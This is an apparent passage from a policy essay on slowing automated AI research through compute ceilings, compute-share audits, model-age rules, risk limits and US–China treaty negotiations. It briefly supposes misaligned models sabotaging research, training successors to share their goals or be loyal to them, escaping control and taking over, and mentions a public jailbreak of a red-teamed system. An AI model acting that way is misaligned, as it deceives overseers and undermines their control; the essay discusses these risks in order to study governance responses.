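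A list of approved algorithms has a more predictable effect. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would reject unlisted methods in any run above 10^22 FLOP, so developers could use new methods only in runs a hundred times smaller than the ceiling. If the ceiling were 100 times below the compute needed to train an automated researcher, new methods would have to improve efficiency 10,000-fold to produce one in these smaller runs. That would take 8.4 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or 4 years if it improved tenfold, twice as long as without the list. MIRI admits that it would be gambling that illicit research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough to train a superintelligence.

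The list would work only if it covered datasets as well as algorithms, and if inspectors could recognise an unlisted method in a developer's code. It would also block harmless improvements. A university training a medium-sized biology model could not use a technique that halved its electricity bill until the technical body approved it. If approval took a year, many researchers would have little reason to look for such techniques, and that might itself slow progress.

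Governments could keep the margin constant by lowering the ceiling as methods improve, but they would have to know how fast the compute needed is falling. Suppose they lowered the ceiling threefold a year while the compute needed fell tenfold. The margin would still shrink by a factor of 3.3 a year, and a hundredfold margin would be gone in 3.8 years. If they matched the true rate, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^22 after 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or two years at the tenfold rate. A single H100 chip can do 10^22 FLOP of training in about four months at full speed, or ten months at a more typical 40%. By then, a rule that at first restricted a few hundred companies and universities would apply to anyone with one such chip.

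The limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calculates that, at historical rates, the size of cluster that inspectors need to monitor would shrink threefold a year. At that rate, MIRI's limit of 16 chips would fall below one chip after two and a half years, and at tenfold a year it would do so after 14 months. MIRI doubts that governments could monitor consumer computers, and considers such monitoring morally undesirable even if they could. Lowering the limit can therefore offset the erosion for a few years at most, with a greater loss of privacy each year.

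None of these measures stops people from using permitted models for research, so governments might also have to monitor inference. Barnett describes two methods. Inspectors could check that chips run only approved models, or they could look for forbidden work such as AI research. The first is less intrusive, but it wouldn't help here, because models that predate the treaty would be on the approved list. The second would mean reading customers' prompts and the models' outputs.

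Governments could reduce this intrusion by monitoring only the organisations that run models on a very large scale. Exempting everyone else would be fairly safe while AI can do only a quarter of the research, because a small group would still need skilled people for the rest. The exemption would become dangerous as AI's share approached 100% and a small group no longer needed those people.

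## Could governments limit automated research without a training ceiling?

A training ceiling limits the size of new models but does not restrict most research, so better methods gradually make it less effective. In the second half of 2026, after employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace automated research, several American researchers proposed limiting the research itself. Depending on the proposal, governments would restrict how much compute companies use to make AI more capable, which models may help with that work, or how much danger a company may create. None of these proposals requires a maximum size for training runs.

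### Fixing the shares of compute

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that each company be required to spend at least 70% of its compute running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research, meaning all the training, experiments and AI agents used to make models more capable. If dangerous capabilities seemed close, they would raise the customer share to 100%, a complete pause, as a stopgap.

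The safety share is harder to enforce because much safety research also improves models. Lifland and colleagues would require a company to publish the results of everything it ran on this compute, along with nearly all the code, so that auditors wouldn't have to separate safety research from capabilities research. A company that used the safety share for capabilities research would be paying for work its competitors could use for free.

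The drawback is that researchers might stop testing safety methods on the company's production code, since they would have to publish that too. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a share of about 5%, allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and raise the share as the rules improved. When they modelled the policy, they assumed that the safety work would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the effective allowance.

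### Logs, audits and a 6% error

Enforcing any such share requires knowing what the chips are being used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips and the chip-hours each one used. For a research job, the log would name the person responsible, the code and data, and any other jobs or agents it started. For a customer's request, the log would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the exchange. It would also include the transcript, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep one.

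AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Any job that advances capabilities would count as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. The company would convert its chips into a common unit, estimate how many stood idle, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would add an estimated error rate and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as harmless. An independent auditor would check the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports in places where false statements carry a penalty, and eventually in their financial disclosures.

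Their example is an imaginary company that devotes 66% of its compute to capabilities: 64% to research and development, and 2% to customer traffic that it later trains on. Pacing reduces the capabilities share to 20%. The customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for other research and misuse screening each rise from 4% to 11%.

Greenblatt's formula (labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45) gives a rough idea of the effect. If people did all the research, the cut would reduce the pace of software progress to

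(20 ÷ 66)^0.45 ≈ 0.58 of what it was.

If AI did all the research on the same chips, the cut would also reduce labour, and the pace would fall to 0.30. The same rule therefore slows research more as automation advances.

However, under a percentage cap, the compute allowed for capabilities research grows with the company's total compute. If that total tripled each year, the company would have as much compute for capabilities research after 13 months as before the rule. In the copy of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

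Dean and Larsen concede that logs and ordinary audits would not be enough if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system much stricter than the basic one, not a trial result. If it means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities might really be using 26%. Under the 5% allowance that Lifland and colleagues suggest, an error of that size could let a company do more than twice the permitted research.

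The accounts could be wrong even if nobody lied. Staff could classify borderline projects in the company's favor, or the company could benefit from research done on computers that the accounts don't cover. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on resources are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that companies could game them fairly easily. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities research. They say the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use its other internal compute in ways that greatly advance capabilities, but that condition would be about as hard to audit as a definition.

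### Keeping new models out of research

Lifland and colleagues offer an alternative to fixed shares: companies could use AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule has the most effect when progress is fastest. If models improve only slightly in nine months, researchers lose little by using older ones, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept the rule. If models improve enormously, the delay stops each one from immediately helping to build the next.

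The delay would also postpone any chance for a misaligned model to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. Outsiders would probably be able to use a new model before its developer could use it for research, which would give them some warning.

To enforce the limit, auditors would have to recognise when a model was helping with AI research and check that the company wasn't using a competitor's newer model instead. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog noted that it is also hard to say when training ends. Developers keep adjusting their models after release. If small updates don't restart the nine-month delay, a company could give an old model much more reinforcement learning and use it for research immediately. If every update restarts the delay, the company couldn't fix a fault in a research model without losing the use of it for nine months.

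A delay postpones full automation but doesn't prevent it, since even the most capable model eventually becomes old enough to use. A stricter version would freeze the level of capability allowed in research, however old the model. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) consider caps on research compute about as good as delays or freezes, or slightly better. They think the best policy would combine a cap with a delay or freeze, because a cap slows research immediately while a delay or freeze has more effect in the long run.

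### Limiting the risk itself

All these rules slow research whether or not it is dangerous. Lifland and colleagues would prefer to limit the danger directly. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would combine the estimates and require each company to keep its risk below a limit, such as 1% a month.

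A company could then advance quickly if it had good evidence of safety. It would also gain, as it would not under a compute cap, from choosing a safer but less efficient design or from withdrawing a model that had tried to make its successor loyal to itself.

The 1% comes from an example in which three companies take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, the chance of an AI takeover is 75%, and regulation reduces it to about 40%. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk for 18 months would produce a total risk of

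1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%.

A monthly limit works badly for a long slowdown, though. If a treaty stretched the same transition to six years and every company stayed at the limit, the total risk would be 89%. To keep it at 40%, the monthly limit would have to be about 0.24%. Governments would do better to set a total for the whole period and divide it up.

Assessors probably also can't tell a 0.24% risk from a 1% risk. METR's existing assessments of AI companies give no numerical estimates of this kind of risk. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to put pressure on assessors, and warn that a government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked. A rule about shares of compute is harder to abuse in this way because it applies equally to every company.

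### Agreeing on thresholds first

IFP would prepare restrictions now and consider imposing them only if research became dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would write guidelines with advice from AI companies, chipmakers and independent evaluators. The guidelines would identify the automated research activities most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff away from that activity. The company could use them instead to serve customers and develop new applications, or to make models safer and society more resilient.

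The guidelines would also specify how closely people must supervise automated research and how a company could shift its resources while staying commercially viable. IFP leaves all the numbers to CAISI. IFP does not argue that today's level of automation justifies restrictions. Even a breach would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources.

This design lets people with different forecasts agree on a plan, since those who expect no danger also expect the restrictions never to apply. But it only works if someone notices in time that a company has crossed a threshold, which was hard even for METR's staff inside Anthropic. IFP would partly address this by giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and placing its staff inside the companies. A bigger weakness for a treaty is that the "then" half of the plan lets governments decide whether to respond. A government that expects its rival only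 to consider a response has little reason to restrain its own companies.

### How they compare with a ceiling

| | What it measures | What a foreign inspector would need | When it could start | Main cost | After full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ceiling | FLOP used to train one model | Records of large clusters and training runs | Once inspectors can account for large clusters | No larger models, even safe ones | Permitted models can still do research |
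| Compute shares | The purpose of each chip-hour | Job logs, code and some transcripts | Soon within one country | Slower improvement, but more service from existing models | Slows both AI researchers and their experiments |
| Model-age rule | When a research model finished training | Proof of which models the company uses, and for what | Soon within one country | Small if progress is slow | Delays each new generation's help |
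| Risk limit | Assessors' estimates of catastrophe | Employee-level access | After assessors agree on methods | Depends on how safely a company works | Works only if assessors can keep up |
| If-then plan | Dangerous activities, with thresholds still to be set | Depends on the thresholds | Guidelines now, restrictions later | Little until a breach | Works only if governments act on earlier thresholds |

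The ceiling's biggest advantage is that it is easier to verify across borders. An inspector has to know why a job ran to check a compute share, but needs only the job's size to check a ceiling. IFP thinks the United States might already be able to enforce rules on its own companies without new technology, because it can take them to court, but no court can enforce them on a rival government. Lifland and colleagues expect an international version to need checks built into hardware, such as devices that monitor network cables, and auditors whom both sides accept.

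A training ceiling would need some of the same monitoring tools as a direct limit on automated research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every rule short of switching off the chips requires an account of all compute, since a cheat could otherwise use unmonitored chips. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who isn't a specialist, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready. If governments signed a treaty to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites until better tools let them switch the data centres back on.

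Lifland and colleagues say the government could impose pacing within the United States almost immediately. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no federal statute covers compute shares or capability limits, and that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Until there is a law, companies can withdraw auditors' access just when an audit threatens to stop them.

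American rules alone could hold for only about a year before China caught up. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China is 4–8 months behind in capabilities and would take roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it would have fewer American models and methods to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can accept losing this lead because its lead in computing power matters more, and there it has about nine times as much as China. Limiting research to an equal share of each country's compute would therefore put China at a disadvantage. If both countries set the limit at 20%, American companies would still have about nine times as much compute for research, whereas a training ceiling sets the same maximum for everyone.

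The public should lose less under compute shares than under a ceiling, at least at first. People would get more use out of existing models, and companies would earn revenue from chips they now use for research. Leicht mentions that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move compute in this direction anyway. Later, the public would lose out because better models would arrive more slowly.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine whether compute for extra safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research. With the baseline settings, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. On this evidence, safety research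 matters much more than slowing down. But the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it provides little evidence about a treaty that would hold AI back for many years.

After full automation, compute shares have a clear advantage over a ceiling, because AI researchers and their experiments both need chips. But compute shares stretch every stage of progress by the same factor, so if each stage is shorter than the last, most of the extra time comes at the beginning. Lifland and colleagues would rather have that time near the end, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can contribute more to safety research. A model-age rule distributes the delay better, though inspectors would find it harder to verify.

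### Adding them to a ceiling

The best reason to combine a training ceiling with limits on research is that they restrict different inputs. Lifland warns that delaying training runs without slowing research creates a "software overhang", a stock of unused methods that a rival could steal or that could produce a burst of progress when large runs resume.

Limits on research would also make the ceiling last longer. If methods improve threefold a year, a hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years. If a limit on research compute slowed progress to 58% of its former rate, the margin would last about seven years, and at 30% it would last 14. The effect would persist only if the treaty limited the amount of compute spent on research, not just the percentage of compute that goes to it.

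A freeze on the models used in research would fill a different gap, because MIRI's draft leaves models that predate it free to work on AI. Under the freeze, those models could still serve hospitals, schools and programmers but could not work on AI itself. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference, at least at the largest organisations.

Governments could also introduce the measures in stages. The United States could start with audited compute accounts, which would reveal large training runs and how much compute goes to research and to customers. It could then negotiate thresholds with China and agree in advance that crossing one would trigger a training ceiling. That would avoid restricting training until there was more evidence of danger. Waiting would be safe only if both countries had inspectors and equipment ready, and if the thresholds were low enough to leave time to use them.

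## Would states accept such a ceiling?

The United States and China are unlikely to accept such a ceiling soon. In 2026, AI company employees, heads of government and campaigners appealed publicly about the pace or control of AI, but the main appeals don't mention a limit on training compute. Some are for tools that would let governments slow AI development later. Others are for limits on AI that improves itself, but don't specify how to measure or enforce those limits.

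### Tools, limits and ceilings

In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", frontier lab employees asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (full text reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

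The letter started with 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. In an early tally, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, although OpenAI expects a need to slow down only "at some point in the future".

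The letter attracted so many signatures partly because it doesn't say whether anyone should slow down. One OpenAI employee who signed wants governments to be ready for "an indefinite ban on AI development", while another is "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, complained that the signatories were "softpedaling" the danger. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone worries about automated research, but not that they would support a ceiling.

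In September, 22 presidents, prime ministers and other senior officials signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. Germany, Canada, Spain, South Africa, Kenya and Singapore were among the countries represented, but the United States and China were not. The leaders want companies to test models before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A meeting is the only consequence they specify for crossing a threshold, and they don't name any thresholds.

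Three days later, civil society organisations went further. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), written with the French AI safety centre CeSIA and The Future Society, urges governments to "limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely". Companies currently set their own limits and judge whether they have crossed them. The statement calls on governments to turn those limits into "a common, independently verified threshold" and to start negotiating on it now. Of the 2026 appeals, it comes closest to a treaty that sets its limit at automated research, but it leaves the threshold and the means of enforcement to the negotiators.

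The Future of Life Institute responded to the leaders on 28 September. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), the institute's policy director, calls on countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe. Brakel also wants governments to invest in hardware verification for a later deal between the United States and China.

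A limit on the *use* of self-improvement would restrict what existing models do inside AI companies, which a training ceiling does not restrict. It is therefore closer to the pacing proposals from American researchers than to MIRI's treaty.

| Text | Main request | Mentions automated research or self-improvement? | Mentions compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools for slowing down later | Yes | No |
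| *A Call for Control* | Testing, common standards and perhaps an institution | No | No |
| AI Safety Connect | A limit, with a verified threshold | Yes | No |
| Brakel | An immediate limit, through pressure on companies | Yes | Only hardware for verification |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A ceiling | Yes, in its introduction | Yes |

Campaigners have also asked for a ban on superintelligence. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures on an FLI letter demanding a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Supporters might accept a compute ceiling as a way to enforce the ban, but they could also accept automated research if they thought governments could stop before superintelligence.

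### What the United States and China have agreed

Donald Trump hosted Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September 2026. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the meeting launched a bilateral dialogue on AI but left the two countries' competition over technology unresolved. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House expected the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November.

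CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) explains that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as their term for artificial intelligence in general, so a dialogue with that title could be entirely about existing systems.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence, without going into a specific definition. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent later gave one concrete result, an agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither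 side has explained how this would work.

None of the commitments reported from the two summits concerns automated AI research or the compute used to train models. The military rule governs how armed forces use AI, however capable it is, and doesn't require either country to admit inspectors. The incident channel could be valuable if a model escaped a company's control, and it might get officials used to exchanging sensitive information. But the channel is for responding to incidents, whereas a ceiling is meant to prevent dangerous models from being built.

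Trump and Xi also describe the problem differently. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi holds that the technology must develop under human control. A Euronews headline from the day of the Shenzhen meeting, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), described a similar split. Xi's position sounds more favourable to a treaty, but "human control" is a loose standard that a largely automated laboratory could still claim to meet.

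### What each side would give up

The main American objection is that a ceiling would give up the country's lead. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, summed up Trump's attitude as "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition", according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

That lead is short. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Under MIRI's ceiling, the United States would keep its lead, because American companies could keep their existing models and their much larger stock of chips, but it would lose the chance to extend it. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a country that reached it seven months early could make almost six years of progress, at today's pace, before its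 rival got there. That is a strong reason to refuse a treaty if American companies could control what they built, but otherwise the country in the lead would just lose control first.

China has more reason to fear that calculation, since it is more likely to come second. But it might also fear that a treaty would make its present disadvantage permanent. Under MIRI's draft, the best American models would stay in use, and Chinese companies could not train a model to match them.

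The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how an arms limit can fail. It limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3, which many Japanese officers resented, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. A compute ceiling looks fairer because the same number applies to everyone. But the countries' existing models and chips would still be unequal, so China would probably want easier access to chips in return for signing. That concession would be hard to get, since the United States tightened its export restrictions just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. More chips would also let China train large models sooner if the treaty collapsed.

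Inspections are a problem for both countries. A ceiling that exempted military data centres would leave an obvious place to train forbidden models, but generals won't want a rival's inspectors inside. Finke points out that countries have accepted intrusive inspections before, when they were afraid enough. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states let the International Atomic Energy Agency into their nuclear facilities, giving an international body unprecedented control.

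The comparison makes the AI case look stronger than it is, because that treaty does not oblige the nuclear powers to open their own weapons programmes. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 is a closer comparison, since American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile sites under it, but they were counting large objects whose purpose everybody knew. Inspectors at a military data centre might be able to rely on outward signs such as power use, without reading any files, but they would have to find the data centre first. AI companies may be less of an obstacle than armies. Brakel says that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have themselves proposed on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems.

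Smaller countries worry more about losing the benefits of AI. The leaders who signed the September call want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". A low ceiling could widen that gap by keeping countries with no frontier company dependent on American and Chinese models. Drafters could offer guaranteed access to those models, though a government might reasonably doubt a guarantee that depends on Washington or Beijing.

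### Would resilience be a better use of effort?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put the effort into reforming institutions instead. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They regard the resilience of society as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

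Part of their case fits the evidence on automated research well. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. Similarly, Anthropic's agents did far better at research with a score than models did at judging research proposals. If that gap persists, people will be needed for longer than the earliest forecasts suggest, and governments will have more time.

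The argument that AI will change things slowly is less reassuring about AI companies than about other organisations. A hospital may take years to reorganise around a new model, but an AI company can use one in its own research immediately, because it has no customers to persuade and few outside rules to satisfy. A ceiling also does less harm if adoption elsewhere is slow, since most organisations would still be years from making full use of existing models and would lose less if nobody trained better ones in the meantime.

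One clear political advantage of resilience is that a country can build it alone. Better-defended computer networks and hospitals prepared for an epidemic are useful even if China does not cooperate or a treaty fails. They offer much less protection against an AI that people could no longer control, which is what supporters of a ceiling fear most. A government that considers such a loss of control unlikely will find resilience the better investment.

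### How would the treaty end?

Governments might be more willing to accept a ceiling if they knew how it could later be raised or removed. Finke examines how this could happen under a treaty much like MIRI's, with China and the members of NATO as parties. A "relaxation condition" would raise the ceiling, perhaps in several steps, and a "termination condition" would end the treaty.

Past treaties offer little guidance on when such a ceiling should end. Finke looks at eight cases, covering nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none defines a point of success at which the whole treaty could lapse. They mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early.

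Finke rates the possible conditions on four qualities. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen. Verifiability is how easily everyone can agree that the condition has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom each country keeps, and precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before.

| Condition for loosening the ceiling | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
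|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties agree later | – | – | High | Medium |

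Preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but nobody knows how to turn it into a test. Finke describes one system that paid testers attacked for a combined 3,000 hours without getting harmful output on all ten test cases. When the public could try, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had used the first result as its condition, governments would have been falsely reassured and raised the ceiling. Counting incidents is easier, but someone who wanted to keep the ceiling could stage one, and a few years without incidents under the ceiling would reveal little about larger models.

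Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The ceiling would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it lapse. Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries committed to studying the ozone layer before they agreed on binding cuts. AI develops much faster, so Finke would impose the restrictions first and work out the conditions afterwards.

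The five-year term may be too long for a treaty meant to prevent automated research. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, a hundredfold margin would run out in the fifth year, so a model trained under the ceiling might be able to automate research before the term ended. Finke acknowledges that AI would keep improving under the ceiling but discusses only how to raise it. To prevent automated research, a treaty would also need a way to lower the ceiling or slow the research behind these efficiency gains.

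The treaty's expiry creates another difficulty, because companies that expected it to lapse could spend its last year preparing for enormous training runs. If an extension needs everyone's consent, the country most eager to resume large training runs can block it. Finke suggests that the agreement of some of the parties might be enough, but a treaty that the United States or China no longer wanted would be worth little to the other.

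A country could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke has in mind a non-member that acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre to house the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who gave notice at once could be free to respond by the time the data centre opened. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

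Four months is a fairly short notice period for withdrawal. START required six months, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years. Of 86 international agreements in a set that Finke cites, 28% had notice periods of about four months or less. A shorter period makes an agreement easier to sign because governments can leave sooner, but it gives the remaining members less warning. After the notice period ended, a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could train a model with 10^27 FLOP in under three weeks.

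The reasoning behind the figure also assumes a ceiling near the frontier, which a rival could reach only by building a new data centre. About 1,000 chips could reach a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a month, and many countries already have that many. If an outsider's ability to reach the ceiling justified withdrawal, members could claim the right to withdraw as soon as the agreement took effect.

States do use withdrawal clauses. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002, and George W. Bush justified the decision by citing the danger of missiles from terrorists and "rogue" states. An American president could similarly cite a hidden project in a third country to leave a compute treaty, even if China had kept its promises.

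### A danger that is also the prize

Preventing automated AI research has some advantages as the goal of a treaty. Governments can disagree about whether AI will cause unemployment, help terrorists or wipe out humanity, but all of these dangers could arrive sooner if AI takes over the research. Companies also say they are close to automating research, which makes it less speculative than superintelligence. Even Soares, who disliked much of the employees' letter, called its warning about automated research "solid". Optimists and pessimists in the field seem to agree more easily on this danger than on how likely AI is to destroy civilisation.

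Unfortunately, automated AI research is also what the competitors most want. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". Governments could do the same. They gave up biological weapons partly because the weapons were of doubtful military use, but automated AI research is clearly useful.

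How much this matters depends on how dangerous each government thinks automated research is. Suppose two countries race to achieve it. The winner gains G and the loser loses the same amount, but there is a probability p that nobody can control the result, in which case both suffer a loss of D. A country that expects to win the race with probability w does better under a treaty if

p × D > (1 − p) × (2w − 1) × G.

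A country that gives itself an 80% chance of winning the race, and puts the chance of losing control at 10%, should sign only if losing control would be more than 5.4 times as bad as losing the race. If it puts the chance of losing control at 2%, that outcome would have to be more than 29 times as bad. A country with a 20% chance of winning should sign even if it sees no danger. The calculation ignores cheating. It also leaves out the benefits automated research might bring to both countries, which would make either less willing to sign.

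This would help explain why Xi calls for cooperation while Trump rejects regulation, but it also gives Americans a reason to distrust Chinese support for a treaty. A government that expects to lose the race gains from a pause whatever it believes about safety. It gains even more if it can continue in secret, so its support is not evidence that it would comply.

The American position would therefore have to change most, and it could if the government came to see losing control as a serious possibility. OpenAI offers a small precedent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how the Hugging Face break-in rattled Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and a leading proponent of faster AI development. OpenAI paused its own training in response, and Altman then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A worse incident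 might persuade a president too. But if automated researchers caused that incident, it would come too late for a ceiling meant to stop development before research was automated.
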